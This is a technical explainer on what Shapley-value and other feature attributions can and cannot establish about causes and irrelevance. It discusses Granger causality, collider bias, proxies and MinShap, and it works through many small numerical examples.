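X contributes 1 if it is added first and nothing if it is added after M, so its Shapley value is 0.5. M gets the remaining 1.5. These values are also the same in both worlds, so treating X's 0.5 as a sign of a cause would be right in world 1 and wrong in world 2. A better attribution method would not help, because every method works from the model and the data, which are identical in both worlds. *One Thing Leads to Another* (Butler, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on finding causes in time series, makes the general point that different processes can generate the same probability distribution, so statistics cannot reveal the effects of interventions without further assumptions.

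Outside knowledge can settle which world we are in. If we know that X always comes before M, world 2 is impossible, because an effect can't precede its cause. *Elements of Causal Inference* (Peters, Janzing and Schölkopf, 2017) states this as a theorem. Two causal graphs that imply the same independences connect the same pairs of variables and can differ only in the direction of some arrows. If every influence takes time, the time order determines those directions.

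Time order is not enough if a relevant variable is missing from the data. In a third world, a hidden variable H has mean 0 and variance 1, X is an exact copy of H, M equals H plus noise with variance 1, and Y equals M plus noise as before. The data are again the same, and X can come before M, but setting X changes neither M nor Y. To rule out this world, we have to know that X and M have no hidden common cause.

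### Granger's reasoning

In 1969 the economist Clive Granger proposed a test for time series that relies on time order. X "Granger-causes" Y if the past of X improves the prediction of Y beyond what the past of Y and of all the other series allows. With Z for the other series and ≤ t for everything up to time t, the condition is

Var(Y at t+1 | X≤t, Y≤t, Z≤t) < Var(Y at t+1 | Y≤t, Z≤t)

For example, suppose today's Y is half of yesterday's Y, plus yesterday's X, plus noise with variance 1. X takes a fresh random value with variance 1 every day. A forecast of Y from its own past has an error variance of 2, and adding the past of X reduces this to 1. The past of Y does not improve a forecast of X. Granger's original procedure fits two linear models of Y, one with the past of X and one without, and tests whether the larger one fits significantly better.

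The definition concerns prediction and does not mention interventions, which is why Butler and colleagues say that most modern definitions of causality disagree with it. Makansi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *You Mostly Walk Alone*, list three conditions under which the step from prediction to cause is nevertheless justified:

- every influence of one series on another takes some time
- the series have no unobserved common causes, a condition known as causal sufficiency
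- the prediction uses all the statistical information in the past of the series

The argument relies on the causal Markov condition. Under this condition, once we know a variable's direct causes, only the variables it influences can provide more information about it. *Discovering contemporaneous and lagged causal relations in autocorrelated nonlinear time series datasets* (2020) notes that a variable in a time series cannot influence anything in its past. Suppose that no past value of X is a direct cause of today's Y. Then all the direct causes of Y that we have measured lie in the past of Y and the other series. Once we know those pasts, the past of X adds no information about Y. So if the past of X improves the best possible prediction, some past value of X must be a direct cause of Y. "Direct" is relative to the measured series, as it was for sales calls. An unmeasured influence on Y alone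 does not affect this conclusion, because it acts as noise.

Faithfulness, the converse of the Markov condition, requires that the data contain no independences except those the graph implies. This rules out coincidences such as two effects that cancel exactly. Under faithfulness, a direct cause always improves the best prediction, so a lack of improvement indicates that a variable is not a direct cause. Makansi and colleagues cite both assumptions because Granger's test is supposed to detect both the presence and the absence of a direct cause. Inferring a cause from a non-zero result requires only the Markov condition.

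A barometer's past readings improve a forecast of storms that uses only past storms, but moving the needle by hand has no effect on the weather. Air pressure is a common cause of the readings and the storms, so the barometer stops helping once the analyst adds a good record of air pressure. *Granger Causality in Extremes* (2024) warns that leaving out relevant variables can lead to spurious causal conclusions. *Deceivingly simple causal effect estimation from time series data* suggests that "Granger (in)dependence" would be a better name for Granger causality, since one series can Granger-cause another even if setting the first would not change the second.

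Infrequent measurement can hide a common cause even when that cause is one of the measured variables. Suppose heavy rain on a Tuesday raises that week's umbrella sales and next week's river level, but someone measures rainfall only on Sundays. Umbrella sales will improve the forecast of the river level, because they carry information about rain that the rainfall series missed. Infrequent measurement can also make an effect appear simultaneous with its cause, and Butler and colleagues say that apparently instantaneous effects are often a sign that measurements were too infrequent.

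They also present a supposed false positive with no noise at all:

Xₜ = 3.9 Xₜ₋₁ (1 − Xₜ₋₁)

Yₜ = 3.7 Yₜ₋₁ (1 − Yₜ₋₁ − 0.2 Xₜ₋₁)

X influences Y, but Y doesn't influence X. Two successive values of Y reveal the value of X that acted between them, so the past of Y predicts X. Butler and colleagues conclude that the test would wrongly find that Y Granger-causes X. This doesn't follow from their own definition, because the past of X already predicts X perfectly, so Y can't improve the prediction. The mistake could occur if the analyst left out the past of X or modelled it badly, for example by fitting a straight line to the first equation. The example therefore illustrates why the test requires the best possible prediction.

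### From lower error to real information

The argument from the Markov condition is about information, but an analyst can observe only the error of particular models. Raskutti and colleagues prove that, under two main conditions, the lowest achievable error is the same with and without a feature exactly when the feature carries no further information about the outcome, given the other features. First, the class of models must be rich enough to contain the true probabilities, including the probabilities given only the other features. Second, the measure of error must be a strictly proper scoring rule, which is a penalty whose average is lowest only when the forecaster reports the true probabilities.

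Whether a feature appears useful can depend on how forecasts are penalized. Suppose an event has a 70% chance. If the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to what actually happened, the best forecast is 70%. If the penalty is the absolute difference between the forecast p and the result, counted as 0 or 1, the average penalty is 0.7 − 0.4p, so the best forecast is 100%. Now suppose a feature splits the cases into equal groups with chances of 60% and 80%. Using the feature lowers the average logarithmic penalty, but the best forecast under the absolute penalty is still 100% for both groups, so the feature appears useless. Similarly, for numerical outcomes, squared error detects a feature that shifts the average but can miss one that changes only the spread.

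A poor measure of error can therefore hide information but can't create it, because the best unrestricted forecast can ignore a feature that carries no further information, whatever the penalty. The richness of the models matters more for a non-zero result. Raskutti and colleagues give an example in which X₁ is spread evenly between −1 and 1, and both X₂ and the outcome equal the square of X₁. X₂ adds no information to X₁. But if the analyst allows only linear models, X₂ predicts the outcome perfectly, while the best prediction from X₁ is the constant 1/3, with a mean squared error of 4/45, or about 0.09, so X₂ gets all the credit. If X₁ is the real cause and X₂ is only a number calculated from it, this is a false positive, which a class of models that included squares would avoid.

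The analyst also has to measure the improvement on data the model was not trained on, because a model with an extra input can almost always fit its training data slightly better, even if the input is random noise.

### How a Shapley analysis differs from Granger's test

Makansi and colleagues use Shapley values to attribute the accuracy of models that forecast the movements of pedestrians, vehicles and basketball players to the models' input features. They describe their analysis as only loosely related to Granger's test, which compares models trained separately with and without a feature and keeps all the other features in both. Their analysis examines a single trained model and averages a feature's contribution over subsets of features, including subsets that lack some of the others.

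The averaging undermines the condition that there are no hidden common causes. In world 2, the analyst has measured M, the common cause of X and Y. But the Shapley formula includes a coalition without M, where M is effectively hidden, and the 0.5 for X comes from that coalition. Granger's comparison corresponds to only one term of the formula, the amount X adds when everything else is present, which is zero.

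Raskutti and colleagues describe a longer chain, X₁ → X₂ → X₃ → Y, in which each variable equals the previous one plus noise. If X₁ and all the noise terms have variance 1, the Shapley values for explained variance are 0.33 for X₁, 0.83 for X₂ and 1.83 for X₃. Only X₃ explains any variance in Y that the other two features don't. All three features are causes of Y here, so each non-zero value happens to point to a real cause. But the same data, and therefore the same Shapley values, could come from a world in which X₃ influences Y and X₂, and X₂ influences X₁. In that world, neither X₁ nor X₂ has any effect on Y.

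The separate terms of the formula are more informative than their average. Ma and Tourani (2020), in *Predictive and Causal Implications of using Shapley Value for Model Interpretation*, assume faithfulness, no hidden common causes, and the best possible prediction for every coalition. They prove that a feature then adds something to every coalition if and only if an arrow connects it directly to the outcome, so a single zero term rules out a direct connection. In the two worlds, M adds 2 to the empty coalition and 1 to X, so it must have a direct connection to Y, while X adds nothing after M and therefore has none. If the time order also rules out an arrow from the outcome to the feature, a feature that adds something to every coalition is a direct cause. Raskutti and colleagues mention MinShap, a method that keeps some of this information by reporting the smallest term instead of the average.

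Examining a single model can prevent this kind of false positive. If the model is the best predictor, f = M, and the analyst uses the marginal value function, X's attribution is zero. Makansi and colleagues also use a fixed model, which makes a causal reading more plausible than if their method found the best prediction for each coalition. They say that positive values suggest a causal influence if influences take time and there are no hidden common causes. They treat the need for optimal prediction mainly as a limit on what one can infer from small values.

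A positive attribution doesn't seem to be enough to identify a cause, even when the analyst has measured every relevant cause, because a model that falls short of the best prediction can still produce false positives. In the subscription simulation by Dillon and colleagues, ad spend got a high attribution although both of its causes were among the inputs, because the training favoured a simple model.

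Some researchers have built causal tests directly on attributions. In *CAUSE*, Zhang, Panum and colleagues (2020) train a neural network on sequences of events, such as diagnoses and prescriptions, to predict how often each type of event will occur next. An attribution method then divides each prediction among the past events, and these contributions are used to calculate a score for every pair of event types. Zhang and colleagues use the scores to look for Granger causality, which they call a weaker notion of causality based on predictability. A hospital would still need all of Granger's conditions to hold to conclude from a high score that preventing one type of event would reduce another.

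### Random assignment

An experiment can replace most of these assumptions. Raskutti and colleagues prove that a feature's association with the outcome equals its causal effect under three conditions. The feature must be assigned independently of how each person would respond to it. The outcome recorded for each person must be the one produced by the value they received. Every value the analyst wants to compare must have a chance of being assigned. A coin flip satisfies the first condition because it depends on nothing about the person, measured or not.

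In the earlier example with rounded numbers, customers with a discount renewed less often than the others because most discounts went to people who didn't need the product. If the company instead assigns discounts by coin flip, both groups contain the same mix of needs, and 60% of customers with a discount renew, compared with 55% of the others. A model with the discount as its only input predicts 0.60 or 0.55, with an average of 0.575. The discount's attribution is +0.025 for customers who got one and −0.025 for the others, and the difference between these attributions, 0.05, is the discount's true effect on the renewal rate.

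This justifies a causal reading of the discount's attribution only. If the model also includes monthly usage, the attribution for usage is no easier to interpret, because the coin flip has not made usage any more independent of customers' needs.

The other inputs must also predate the assignment. Suppose the company adds a satisfaction survey that it carried out after offering the discounts. The discount may affect renewal partly through satisfaction, in which case the two features share the credit. Satisfaction may also be a collider, meaning that both the discount and a need for the product increase it. Among equally satisfied customers, those without a discount will then tend to need the product more, which restores the association between discount and need that the coin flip removed. As a result, the discount could get a non-zero attribution even if it had no effect on renewal.

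Dillon and colleagues' simulation contains an accidental experiment of this kind, because their code chooses the number of sales calls at random. The model with all the inputs still underestimated the effect of calls, because much of that effect was attributed to another input, interactions, which the calls had caused. A model with sales calls as its only input came closer to the true effect. The attributions for the regional economy were about right even in the full model, because in the simulation the economy is independent of every other influence on renewal, measured or unmeasured. Dillon and colleagues note that such independence is uncommon outside experiments.

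A company that can't randomise a feature may be able to randomise something that influences it. For example, it could email a random group of customers to encourage them to try a new product feature, then estimate the feature's effect on renewal from the difference between the groups. This is an instrumental variable design. It requires the further assumption that the email affects renewal only by getting people to use the feature.

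### Confounders, proxies and effects

Without randomisation, the best-known source of false positives is a hidden confounder. In the subscription example, product need is one, and it gave the discount's attribution the wrong sign. Double machine learning, a method designed to estimate causal effects, has the same weakness. It predicts both the feature and the outcome from the possible confounders, then checks whether the unpredicted parts of the two are related. Dillon and colleagues tried it on the same example. For ad spend, whose causes are in the data, it correctly found no evidence of an effect (p = 0.85). For the discount, it estimated a large negative effect because no column in the data measures product need.

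A proxy can get a high attribution even when the data include every common cause. Ma and Tourani construct a case with three independent causes, A, B and C, and an outcome T that equals their sum plus noise. Another feature, S, equals the same sum plus separate noise. The three causes and both noise terms have equal variance. S is neither a cause nor an effect of T, and it adds no information about T once A, B and C are known. But S alone explains 9/16 of the variance of T, while each cause alone explains 1/4. The Shapley value of S is 0.255, compared with 0.165 for each cause. S has the higher value because it is a good substitute for the missing causes in coalitions that lack some of them. Any summary score that combines several causes, such as an overall rating of a borrower's finances, could get a high attribution for the same reason.

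Effects of the outcome are often even better predictors than its causes. An insulin prescription is strong evidence of diabetes, but withholding insulin prevents no diabetes. Better prediction does not remove this problem. Ma and Tourani restate a standard result about the smallest set of features that contains all the available information about an outcome. Under faithfulness and with no hidden common causes, this set, called the Markov boundary, consists of

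- the outcome's direct causes
- its direct effects
- the other direct causes of those effects

Even a perfect model with unlimited data would therefore rely on features that do not cause the outcome, unless the analyst removed every feature that comes after the outcome.

The dates in a database may not show which event came first. Medical records usually date diabetes from its diagnosis, but the disease began earlier and may already have raised the blood glucose readings taken before that date. The undiagnosed disease is then a hidden common cause of the readings and the diagnosis. If a model predicts the diagnosis from those readings, a positive attribution for a reading is therefore not evidence that the reading, or whatever it measures, caused the disease.

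### Breakfast and diabetes

The other causes of an outcome's effects are the least intuitive members of its Markov boundary, because they can be unrelated to the outcome itself. In Martin and Haufe's example, a patient eats breakfast before a blood glucose test, against the doctor's instructions. The doctor wants to infer from the reading whether the patient has diabetes, but carbohydrates also raise it.

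In a simplified version, C is the amount of carbohydrate in the breakfast, Y is the severity of the diabetes, and U covers all other influences on the reading. They are independent normal variables, each measured from its average and with variance 1. The reading is

G = C + Y + U

One breakfast has no influence on whether a patient has diabetes, and C and Y are statistically independent as well. But anyone who knows C can subtract it from the reading, which leaves Y + U. On average, half of that sum is due to Y, so the best prediction is

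E[Y | G, C] = (G − C)/2

Two patients both have a reading of 2. The one who ate an average breakfast has a predicted severity of 1. The other ate a breakfast with C = 2, which fully explains the high reading, so that patient's predicted severity is 0.

With the marginal value function, C gets an attribution of −C/2, which is negative for every breakfast above the average. The result is less simple if each coalition's value is the best prediction from the features it keeps:

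| Features kept | Best prediction of Y | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 |
| G | G/3 | 1/3 |
| G and C | (G − C)/2 | 1/2 |

C contributes nothing if it is added first and (G − C)/2 − G/3 if it is added second. Its Shapley value is the average of these two contributions, G/12 − C/4. Among patients with the same reading, the attribution falls by 1/4 for each extra unit of carbohydrate. A loss-based attribution using explained variance also gives C some credit, assigning 1/12 to C and 5/12 to G.

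All three attributions for C correctly describe how breakfast contributes to the prediction. Read as causal claims, the negative ones would mean that a large breakfast protects against diabetes, but neither C nor Y causes the other, and they have no common cause. C is a suppressor, a feature that helps only by removing noise from another feature. It helps here because G is a collider, meaning that C and Y both influence it. Among patients with the same G reading, those who ate more must therefore be less ill on average.

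Martin and Haufe's own version uses more realistic numbers. In their simulation, 15% of patients have diabetes, which raises the reading by 40, and each unit of carbohydrate raises it by 0.4. The remaining noise has a standard deviation of 10. For a reading of 125, the probability of diabetes is over 95% if the patient ate 20 units of carbohydrate and under 5% if the patient ate 60. High carbohydrate intake again has a negative Shapley value.

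Collider bias can also reverse the sign of the attribution for a feature that is associated with the disease. In a second simulation, Martin and Haufe predict type 2 diabetes from body mass index (BMI), blood glucose and average blood sugar. On its own, a high BMI is associated with more diabetes, as it is in reality. But BMI and diabetes both influence the two blood measurements, so among patients with similar blood results, a high BMI is associated with less diabetes. The coalitions that contain a blood measurement outweigh the one that doesn't, so the Shapley value for a high BMI is negative. A reader without medical knowledge would have no reason to doubt that value.

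One possible remedy is to judge each feature on its own. In the breakfast example, C then gets zero, because breakfast alone carries no information about diabetes. G still gets a positive attribution, even though a drug that lowered the reading on the day of the test would not cure the disease. Confounders and proxies also remain a problem. This approach also misses information that only a combination of features contains. For example, if an outcome occurs exactly when two fair coin flips differ, neither flip alone helps predict it.

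Martin and Haufe argue that observations alone cannot remove collider bias in general, because recognising a collider requires knowledge of the causal graph. They therefore propose a version of the Shapley value that uses the graph. The breakfast data can also come from a very different world, in which the reading G comes first, with variance 3, C equals G/3 plus noise with variance 2/3, and Y equals (G − C)/2 plus noise with variance 1/2. All the variances and covariances are the same as before. But in this world, setting C one unit higher lowers Y by half a unit, so the marginal attribution of −C/2 has a correct causal interpretation.

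In the second world, C and Y are independent only by coincidence, because the negative effect of C on Y exactly cancels the association that G creates between them. Faithfulness rules out such coincidences. If we also assume that there are no hidden common causes, the breakfast data are enough to identify G as a collider, because C and Y are independent on their own but dependent given G. The separate rows of the table show this pattern, since C explains none of the variance alone and 1/6 of it after G. The average of 1/12 does not, because a weak cause could have the same average.

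## What does a small or zero attribution establish?

Readers also use attributions to dismiss features. A near-zero score for blood pressure in a risk model does not, on its own, establish that the model ignores blood pressure or that blood pressure has no influence on the disease.

If a model doesn't use an input, changing that input never changes the output. Under the marginal value function, the input then adds nothing to any coalition, so its Shapley value is zero. This remains true when software samples only some of the coalitions, as long as it uses the same replacement values before and after adding the input. But an input can also have a Shapley value of zero when the model does use it.

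With a conditional value function, even an input the model doesn't use can get a non-zero score, because features are correlated or data are sparse. *Error Analysis of Shapley Value-Based Model Explanations* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the effect of sparse data with a model f = 10x₂ and two independent features, both with mean zero. One of 100 observations has x₁ = 5, far above all the others, and x₂ = 1, so its output is 10. To estimate the expected output given only x₁ = 5, the method averages the output over all observations with that value. Only this observation has it, so the estimate is 10 instead of 0. The unused input x₁ then gets an attribution of about 5, half of the prediction.

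### How a real cause can get zero

Sometimes the model never learned to use the cause. The data may contain too few examples of the cause's influence, or a penalty on complexity may have removed it, as the lasso does with many genes in a correlated group. Makansi and colleagues found that forecasting models made practically no use of neighbouring pedestrians on standard benchmarks. A cause can also add nothing to the prediction when a mediator is measured, as in the earlier example where X influences Y only through M and the best model uses M alone.

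When two features are redundant, one can receive all of the attribution and the other none. Suppose a dataset lists a price in two currencies, with x₁ = 2x₂. Zhao and colleagues compare the models 10x₁ + x₂ and x₁ + 19x₂, which both equal 21x₂, so their predictions are identical. If both prices average zero, the marginal attributions at x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1 are 20 and 1 for the first model, and 2 and 19 for the second. A third model, 21x₂, would give x₁ an attribution of zero. Leave-one-out importance with retraining is zero for both prices because either can replace the other, although removing both would make the predictions much worse.

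An attribution can also be zero because the feature's value equals the reference value. In a linear model, a patient with average blood pressure gets a marginal attribution of zero for it, however large the coefficient. If every patient in the data took the same dose of a drug, the dose gets zero for all of them, even if the drug saved their lives. Similarly, a rare cause can rank low globally even if its effect is large. Suppose one person in a thousand carries a gene variant, and the model adds 0.5 to carriers' predicted risk, whatever their other features. The variant's attribution is almost 0.5 for carriers, but its mean absolute attribution over the population is about 0.001.

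A feature that influences the outcome may get a small or zero attribution because the class of models can't represent the influence or the measure of error isn't sensitive to it. For example, if both low and high levels of a hormone do harm, and the levels are spread evenly around the healthy one, the best straight line through the data is flat, so a linear model gives the hormone zero attribution. The same happens if an outcome occurs exactly when two fair coin flips differ. The best linear prediction is always 1/2, so both flips get zero attribution, although together they determine the outcome. As noted earlier, squared error can miss a feature that changes only the spread of the outcome.

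### When contributions cancel

A model can also rely heavily on an input that gets exactly zero, because the Shapley formula averages positive and negative contributions. Let x₁ and x₂ be independent fair coins with values +1 and −1, and let f = x₁ − 2x₁x₂. For the case where both coins are 1, the marginal value function gives:

| Inputs kept | Average output |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| x₁ | 1 |
| x₂ | 0 |
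| both | −1 |

Adding x₁ first raises the average output by 1, and adding it second lowers the average output by 1, so its Shapley value is 0. The Shapley value of x₂ is the average of 0 and −2, which is −1. Flipping x₁ still moves the output from −1 to 1, so a reader would be wrong to conclude from these values that only x₂ matters for this case.

The attribution of x₁ is zero only in some cases. It equals x₁(1 − x₂), which is 0 when x₂ = 1 and either 2 or −2 when x₂ = −1. Its mean absolute value over the four equally likely combinations of input values is 1, the same as for x₂, so the two inputs would tie in a SHAP ranking. Averaging the signed attributions would be useless, because with independent inputs that average is zero for every input of every model.

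If the inputs are independent and an input's exact marginal attribution is zero in every possible case, the model's output does not depend on that input. The output can then be written as a sum of uncorrelated parts, each depending on a different set of inputs, and an input's attribution contains a share of every part that depends on it. Uncorrelated parts can cancel in some cases but not in all. When the inputs are dependent, zero attribution throughout the data is less conclusive. Suppose the two coins always match and f = x₁x₂. The output is 1 for every real case, and each input lowers the average output by 1 if it is added first and raises it by 1 if it is added second. These effects average to zero, so both inputs get zero attribution throughout the data even though the model uses them.

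Raskutti and colleagues point out that other methods can lose information in the same way. Integrated gradients adds up slopes along a path from a baseline to the input, and slopes of opposite sign cancel. For f(x) = x(1 − x), with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, the output rises to 1/4 and falls back to 0, so the attribution is zero. A partial dependence curve plots the average output against one input while the others vary as they do in the data. If f = x₁x₂ and x₂ is zero on average, the curve for x₁ is flat. It is unclear how often such cancellations matter in practice.

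Influences in the world can also cancel, and then even a perfect model gives an attribution of zero. In the earlier subscription example, a discount raises the renewal rate by five percentage points among both customers who need the product and those who don't. Suppose sales staff give discounts to 45% of the customers who need the product and 55% of the others. Then the renewal rate is 57.5% both with and without a discount, and a model with the discount as its only input would give it an attribution of exactly zero.

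### Relevant features that score zero

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, define relevance without using averages. A set of inputs is sufficient if fixing them at their current values guarantees the current prediction, whatever values the other inputs take. An input is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, which is a sufficient set that stops being sufficient if any member is removed.

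One of their classifiers has three binary inputs. It outputs x₁ when x₃ = 0 and x₂ when x₃ = 1, so x₃ works as a switch. If all three inputs are 1, the output is 1 and the minimal sufficient sets are {x₁, x₂} and {x₂, x₃}, so all three inputs are relevant. With all input combinations equally likely, the Shapley values of x₁, x₂ and x₃ are 0.125, 0.375 and 0. The switch gets zero because it lowers the average output by 0.25 when it joins x₁, raises it by the same amount when it joins x₂, and otherwise changes nothing.

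Flipping the switch alone would not change the output in this case, which could justify the zero. But a feature can also receive a zero when flipping it alone does change the output, as an example in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) shows. A small regression tree outputs 1 whenever x₁ = 1. When x₁ = 0, it outputs 1.5 if x₂ = 1 and −0.5 if x₂ = 0. When both inputs are 1, x₁ has a Shapley value of 0 and x₂ has a value of 0.25. Yet flipping x₁ raises the output to 1.5, while flipping x₂ changes nothing. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) extends the criticism to models whose output cannot jump when an input changes slightly.

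These examples prove that such zeros exist, but not that they are common. Huang and Marques-Silva show that, for every odd number of inputs from three up, some classifiers have a relevant feature with a value of zero, and they give a minimum number of such classifiers. For seven binary inputs, this minimum is 254 out of 2¹²⁸ possible classifiers. They call their bounds loose, so the true number may be much larger.

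One objection is that relevance and Shapley values measure different things. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) replies that it is hard to see what the values could mean that would not mislead decision-makers. It also cites an earlier justification of Shapley values, that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets zero. The examples don't refute this principle, because it allows a feature that does influence the prediction to get zero too. They are still important because they refute the common reading of zero as "no contribution".

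Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, conclude that the value function is at fault, and they keep the Shapley formula. The corrected scores that followed give a coalition the value 1 if it is sufficient for the prediction and 0 if it isn't. *The Explanation Game* (2025) describes these scores as crediting a feature for making sets of fixed features sufficient. Adding a feature can never make a sufficient set insufficient, so no contribution is negative and contributions can't cancel out. A feature therefore gets zero exactly when it is irrelevant in the sense defined above. In the regression tree, x₁ now gets 1 and x₂ gets 0. In the classifier with the switch, the scores become 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6.

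The corrected zero still applies to only one case. In the regression tree, x₂ gets zero when x₁ = 1 but determines the output when x₁ = 0. The scores also do not show how much the output would change, and for numerical outputs someone must decide how large a change must be to count. Checking sufficiency over every possible input is too slow for complex models, so the nuSHAP software can check a sample instead. A zero then means only that the sample contains no evidence that the feature is relevant.

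Létoffé and colleagues compared the feature rankings from nuSHAP and SHAP on ten tabular datasets and a set of handwritten digits, using a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1 and gives more weight to the top few features. The average overlap was 0.84 for a small dataset of iris flowers and 0 for the digits. They conclude that the rankings have essentially no correlation, which fits the digits much better than the flowers. The comparison shows that the choice of value function affects the rankings, but because the two methods measure different things, disagreement alone doesn't show which ranking is more useful.

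### Kinds of irrelevance

The null importance framework of Raskutti and colleagues sorts these problems by the kind of irrelevance a zero is supposed to indicate. Three of these kinds match the claims distinguished at the start: functional irrelevance (the input doesn't change the model's output), risk-based irrelevance (the feature doesn't help to predict the outcome) and causal irrelevance (the feature doesn't cause the outcome). Functional irrelevance can hold everywhere or only near a particular case. The framework also defines two statistical kinds. A feature is marginally irrelevant if it carries no information about the outcome by itself, and conditionally irrelevant if it carries none beyond what the other features provide.

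A feature can be irrelevant in one sense and relevant in another. When an outcome occurs exactly if two fair coin flips differ, each flip is marginally irrelevant but conditionally relevant. Another of the paper's examples of this contrast fails because its outcome is a copy of one feature, so no other feature can add information once that one is known. The framework also helps distinguish standards of fairness. Demographic parity requires predictions to be statistically independent of a protected attribute such as sex, while counterfactual fairness requires that intervening on the attribute would not change the predictions. The copy of the census model described earlier, which no longer used the input for sex, shows that functional irrelevance does not ensure demographic parity.

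The next two questions in the framework are whether an irrelevant feature always gets an attribution of zero, and whether a feature with zero attribution is always irrelevant. The answers below assume exact calculations and unlimited data. They follow the paper's classification, except for the last-column answer for loss-based Shapley values, which comes from *MinShap* (Zheng and Raskutti, 2026).

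| Method | The feature is irrelevant if | Irrelevance guarantees zero | Zero guarantees irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the outcome | it carries no information by itself | yes | no |
| Mutual information, a general measure of dependence | it carries no information by itself | yes | yes |
| Generalised covariance measure, which correlates what the other features fail to predict | it adds no information to the others | yes | no |
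| Impurity score of a decision tree | it adds no information to the others | no | no |
| Leave-one-out with retraining | the lowest error is the same without it | yes | yes |
| Loss-based Shapley value | the lowest error is the same without it | no | yes, with the best predictor for every coalition |
| Causal Shapley value | setting it changes no coalition's value | yes | no |
| Integrated gradients | the output does not depend on it along the path | yes | no |
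| Saliency map | the output does not depend on it near the case | yes | no |
| Partial dependence | the average output is the same at all its values | yes | yes |

A "yes" in the last column applies only to the kind of irrelevance in that row. For example, a flat partial dependence curve guarantees that the average output is constant, but not that the model ignores the input. Saliency maps are an example of a "no". Raskutti and colleagues found that the maps for images of the digit 0 were almost blank when the model classified the image correctly with high confidence, because the output had levelled off.

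For loss-based Shapley values, a zero can establish that a feature is irrelevant, which is the reverse of the inference that attributions of a prediction allow. If the analyst finds the best predictor for every coalition, an extra feature can never raise the lowest error, so every contribution is zero or positive, and the average is zero only if they all are. A feature with a zero value is then useless both by itself and in every combination, which also rules out the two coin flips. But an irrelevant feature can still get a nonzero value, because of the credit from smaller coalitions described earlier.

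The result for causal Shapley values needs a correction. These values use the average output after intervening to set the kept features, which lets other features change in response. Raskutti and colleagues' formula requires only that setting the feature by itself leaves this average unchanged, which is not enough. Suppose f = x₁x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are again independent coins with values +1 and −1. Setting x₁ alone leaves the average at 0. But if x₂ is already set to 1, setting x₁ to 1 raises the average from 0 to 1, so x₁ gets a Shapley value of 1/2. The guarantee requires that setting the feature leaves the average unchanged in every coalition, as the paper's proof assumes.

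The knockoff method compares each feature with an artificial copy that carries no extra information about the outcome. It limits the expected share of irrelevant features among those it selects. It provides no such guarantee for the features it leaves out, so failing to select a feature is not evidence that the feature is irrelevant.

### MinShap

MinShap, the method mentioned earlier that reports a feature's smallest contribution instead of its average one, is meant to make zero easier to interpret. With V(S) as the negative of the lowest error from the features in S, its value for feature j is

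MinShapⱼ = min over S of [ V(S ∪ {j}) − V(S) ]

where S runs over all coalitions without j. In the earlier chain X₁ → X₂ → X₃ → Y, all three features had positive Shapley values. Their MinShap values are 0, 0 and 1, so only the feature that adds something to all the others keeps a positive score.

Zheng and Raskutti prove that a MinShap value of zero means the feature adds nothing to the full set, provided null monotonicity holds. Under this condition, a feature that adds nothing to one coalition also adds nothing to any larger coalition containing it. The two coin flips violate this condition. Neither flip helps by itself, so both get a MinShap value of zero, although each is essential once the other is known. MinShap also gave zero to every feature in the framework's simulations of interactions.

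Zheng and Raskutti argue that null monotonicity follows from faithfulness if the outcome influences none of the features, but their proof overlooks a case. Suppose A and B are independent features, the outcome equals B plus noise, and a third feature, K, equals A plus B plus separate noise. A doesn't help predict the outcome by itself, but it improves a prediction from K, just as knowing a patient's breakfast made the blood glucose reading more informative. So null monotonicity fails, although the outcome influences none of the features. MinShap still gives the right answer if B is in the data, because A adds nothing once B is known. If B is missing, MinShap gives A zero even though A improves the prediction from K.

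That last zero misstates A's role in prediction, but it is correct as a causal claim because A has no effect on the outcome. Under faithfulness, a single zero rules out a direct effect but not an indirect one, as with the separate terms of the Shapley formula. In the chain, for example, X₁ and X₂ get zero, but changing either would change Y.

*Min-Marginal Power Indices for Multi-Objective Feature Selection* (2026) uses a feature's minimum marginal contribution when each coalition of features either passes or fails a test. A feature scores −1 if adding it makes some passing coalition fail, and +1 only if every coalition fails without it and passes with it. All other features score zero, and the paper warns that a zero score does not mean a feature has no predictive value.

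### What would justify "no effect"

The best way to check a claim that the model ignores an input is to read the program or change the input in many different cases. For a claim about the world, random assignment provides the best evidence. Under the conditions described earlier, a randomly assigned feature that is statistically independent of the outcome has no causal effect on the outcome's distribution. This applies only to the values that people were assigned, so a trial of two low doses can't show that a high dose is harmless.

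A treatment can affect people without changing the overall distribution of outcomes. Suppose each person's outcome is x₁x₂, where x₁ is a treatment and x₂ is a trait, both +1 or −1, and half of people have each value of the trait. Changing everyone's treatment from +1 to −1 reverses every outcome, but half of the outcomes are still +1 and half are −1. To detect this effect, the analyst has to look at the two trait groups separately.

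Without an experiment, concluding that a feature has no effect on the outcome depends on faithfulness. If a feature affects the outcome, a chain of arrows leads from one to the other, and faithfulness implies that the two are associated before we account for any other features. So if they are independent, the feature has no effect, even if some common causes are hidden. If they are independent only after we account for the other features, we can rule out a direct effect but not one that passes through those features.

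The faithfulness assumption rules out coincidences like the discount with the 57.5% renewal rates. Perfect cancellation is unlikely, but limited data may not distinguish it from near-cancellation, which is much more likely. An estimated zero therefore needs an uncertainty interval.

Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, provide a confidence interval for mean absolute SHAP values. These SHAP values explain the true average outcome for each combination of features, not the predictions of one fitted model. The absolute value has a sharp corner at zero, where standard methods fail, so they replace it with a smooth curve that gets closer to it as the sample grows. Taking absolute values also stops positive and negative errors from cancelling. If a feature's true attributions are all zero but the estimates have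 normal errors with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.1, the mean absolute attribution is about 0.08. Their estimator includes corrections for errors in the estimated attributions and outcomes.

If a feature is completely irrelevant, the usual interval formula also fails, because the estimated variance shrinks towards zero along with the estimate. Whitehouse and colleagues therefore set a minimum for the variance. With a minimum of 0.25 and 10,000 observations, a 95% interval extends at least 0.0098 on either side of the estimate. This may be wider than necessary, but in large samples the interval contains the true value at least 95% of the time. The method assumes that the feature combinations created by marginal draws can occur in reality, so it does not cover features that are exact copies of each other or combinations that are impossible.

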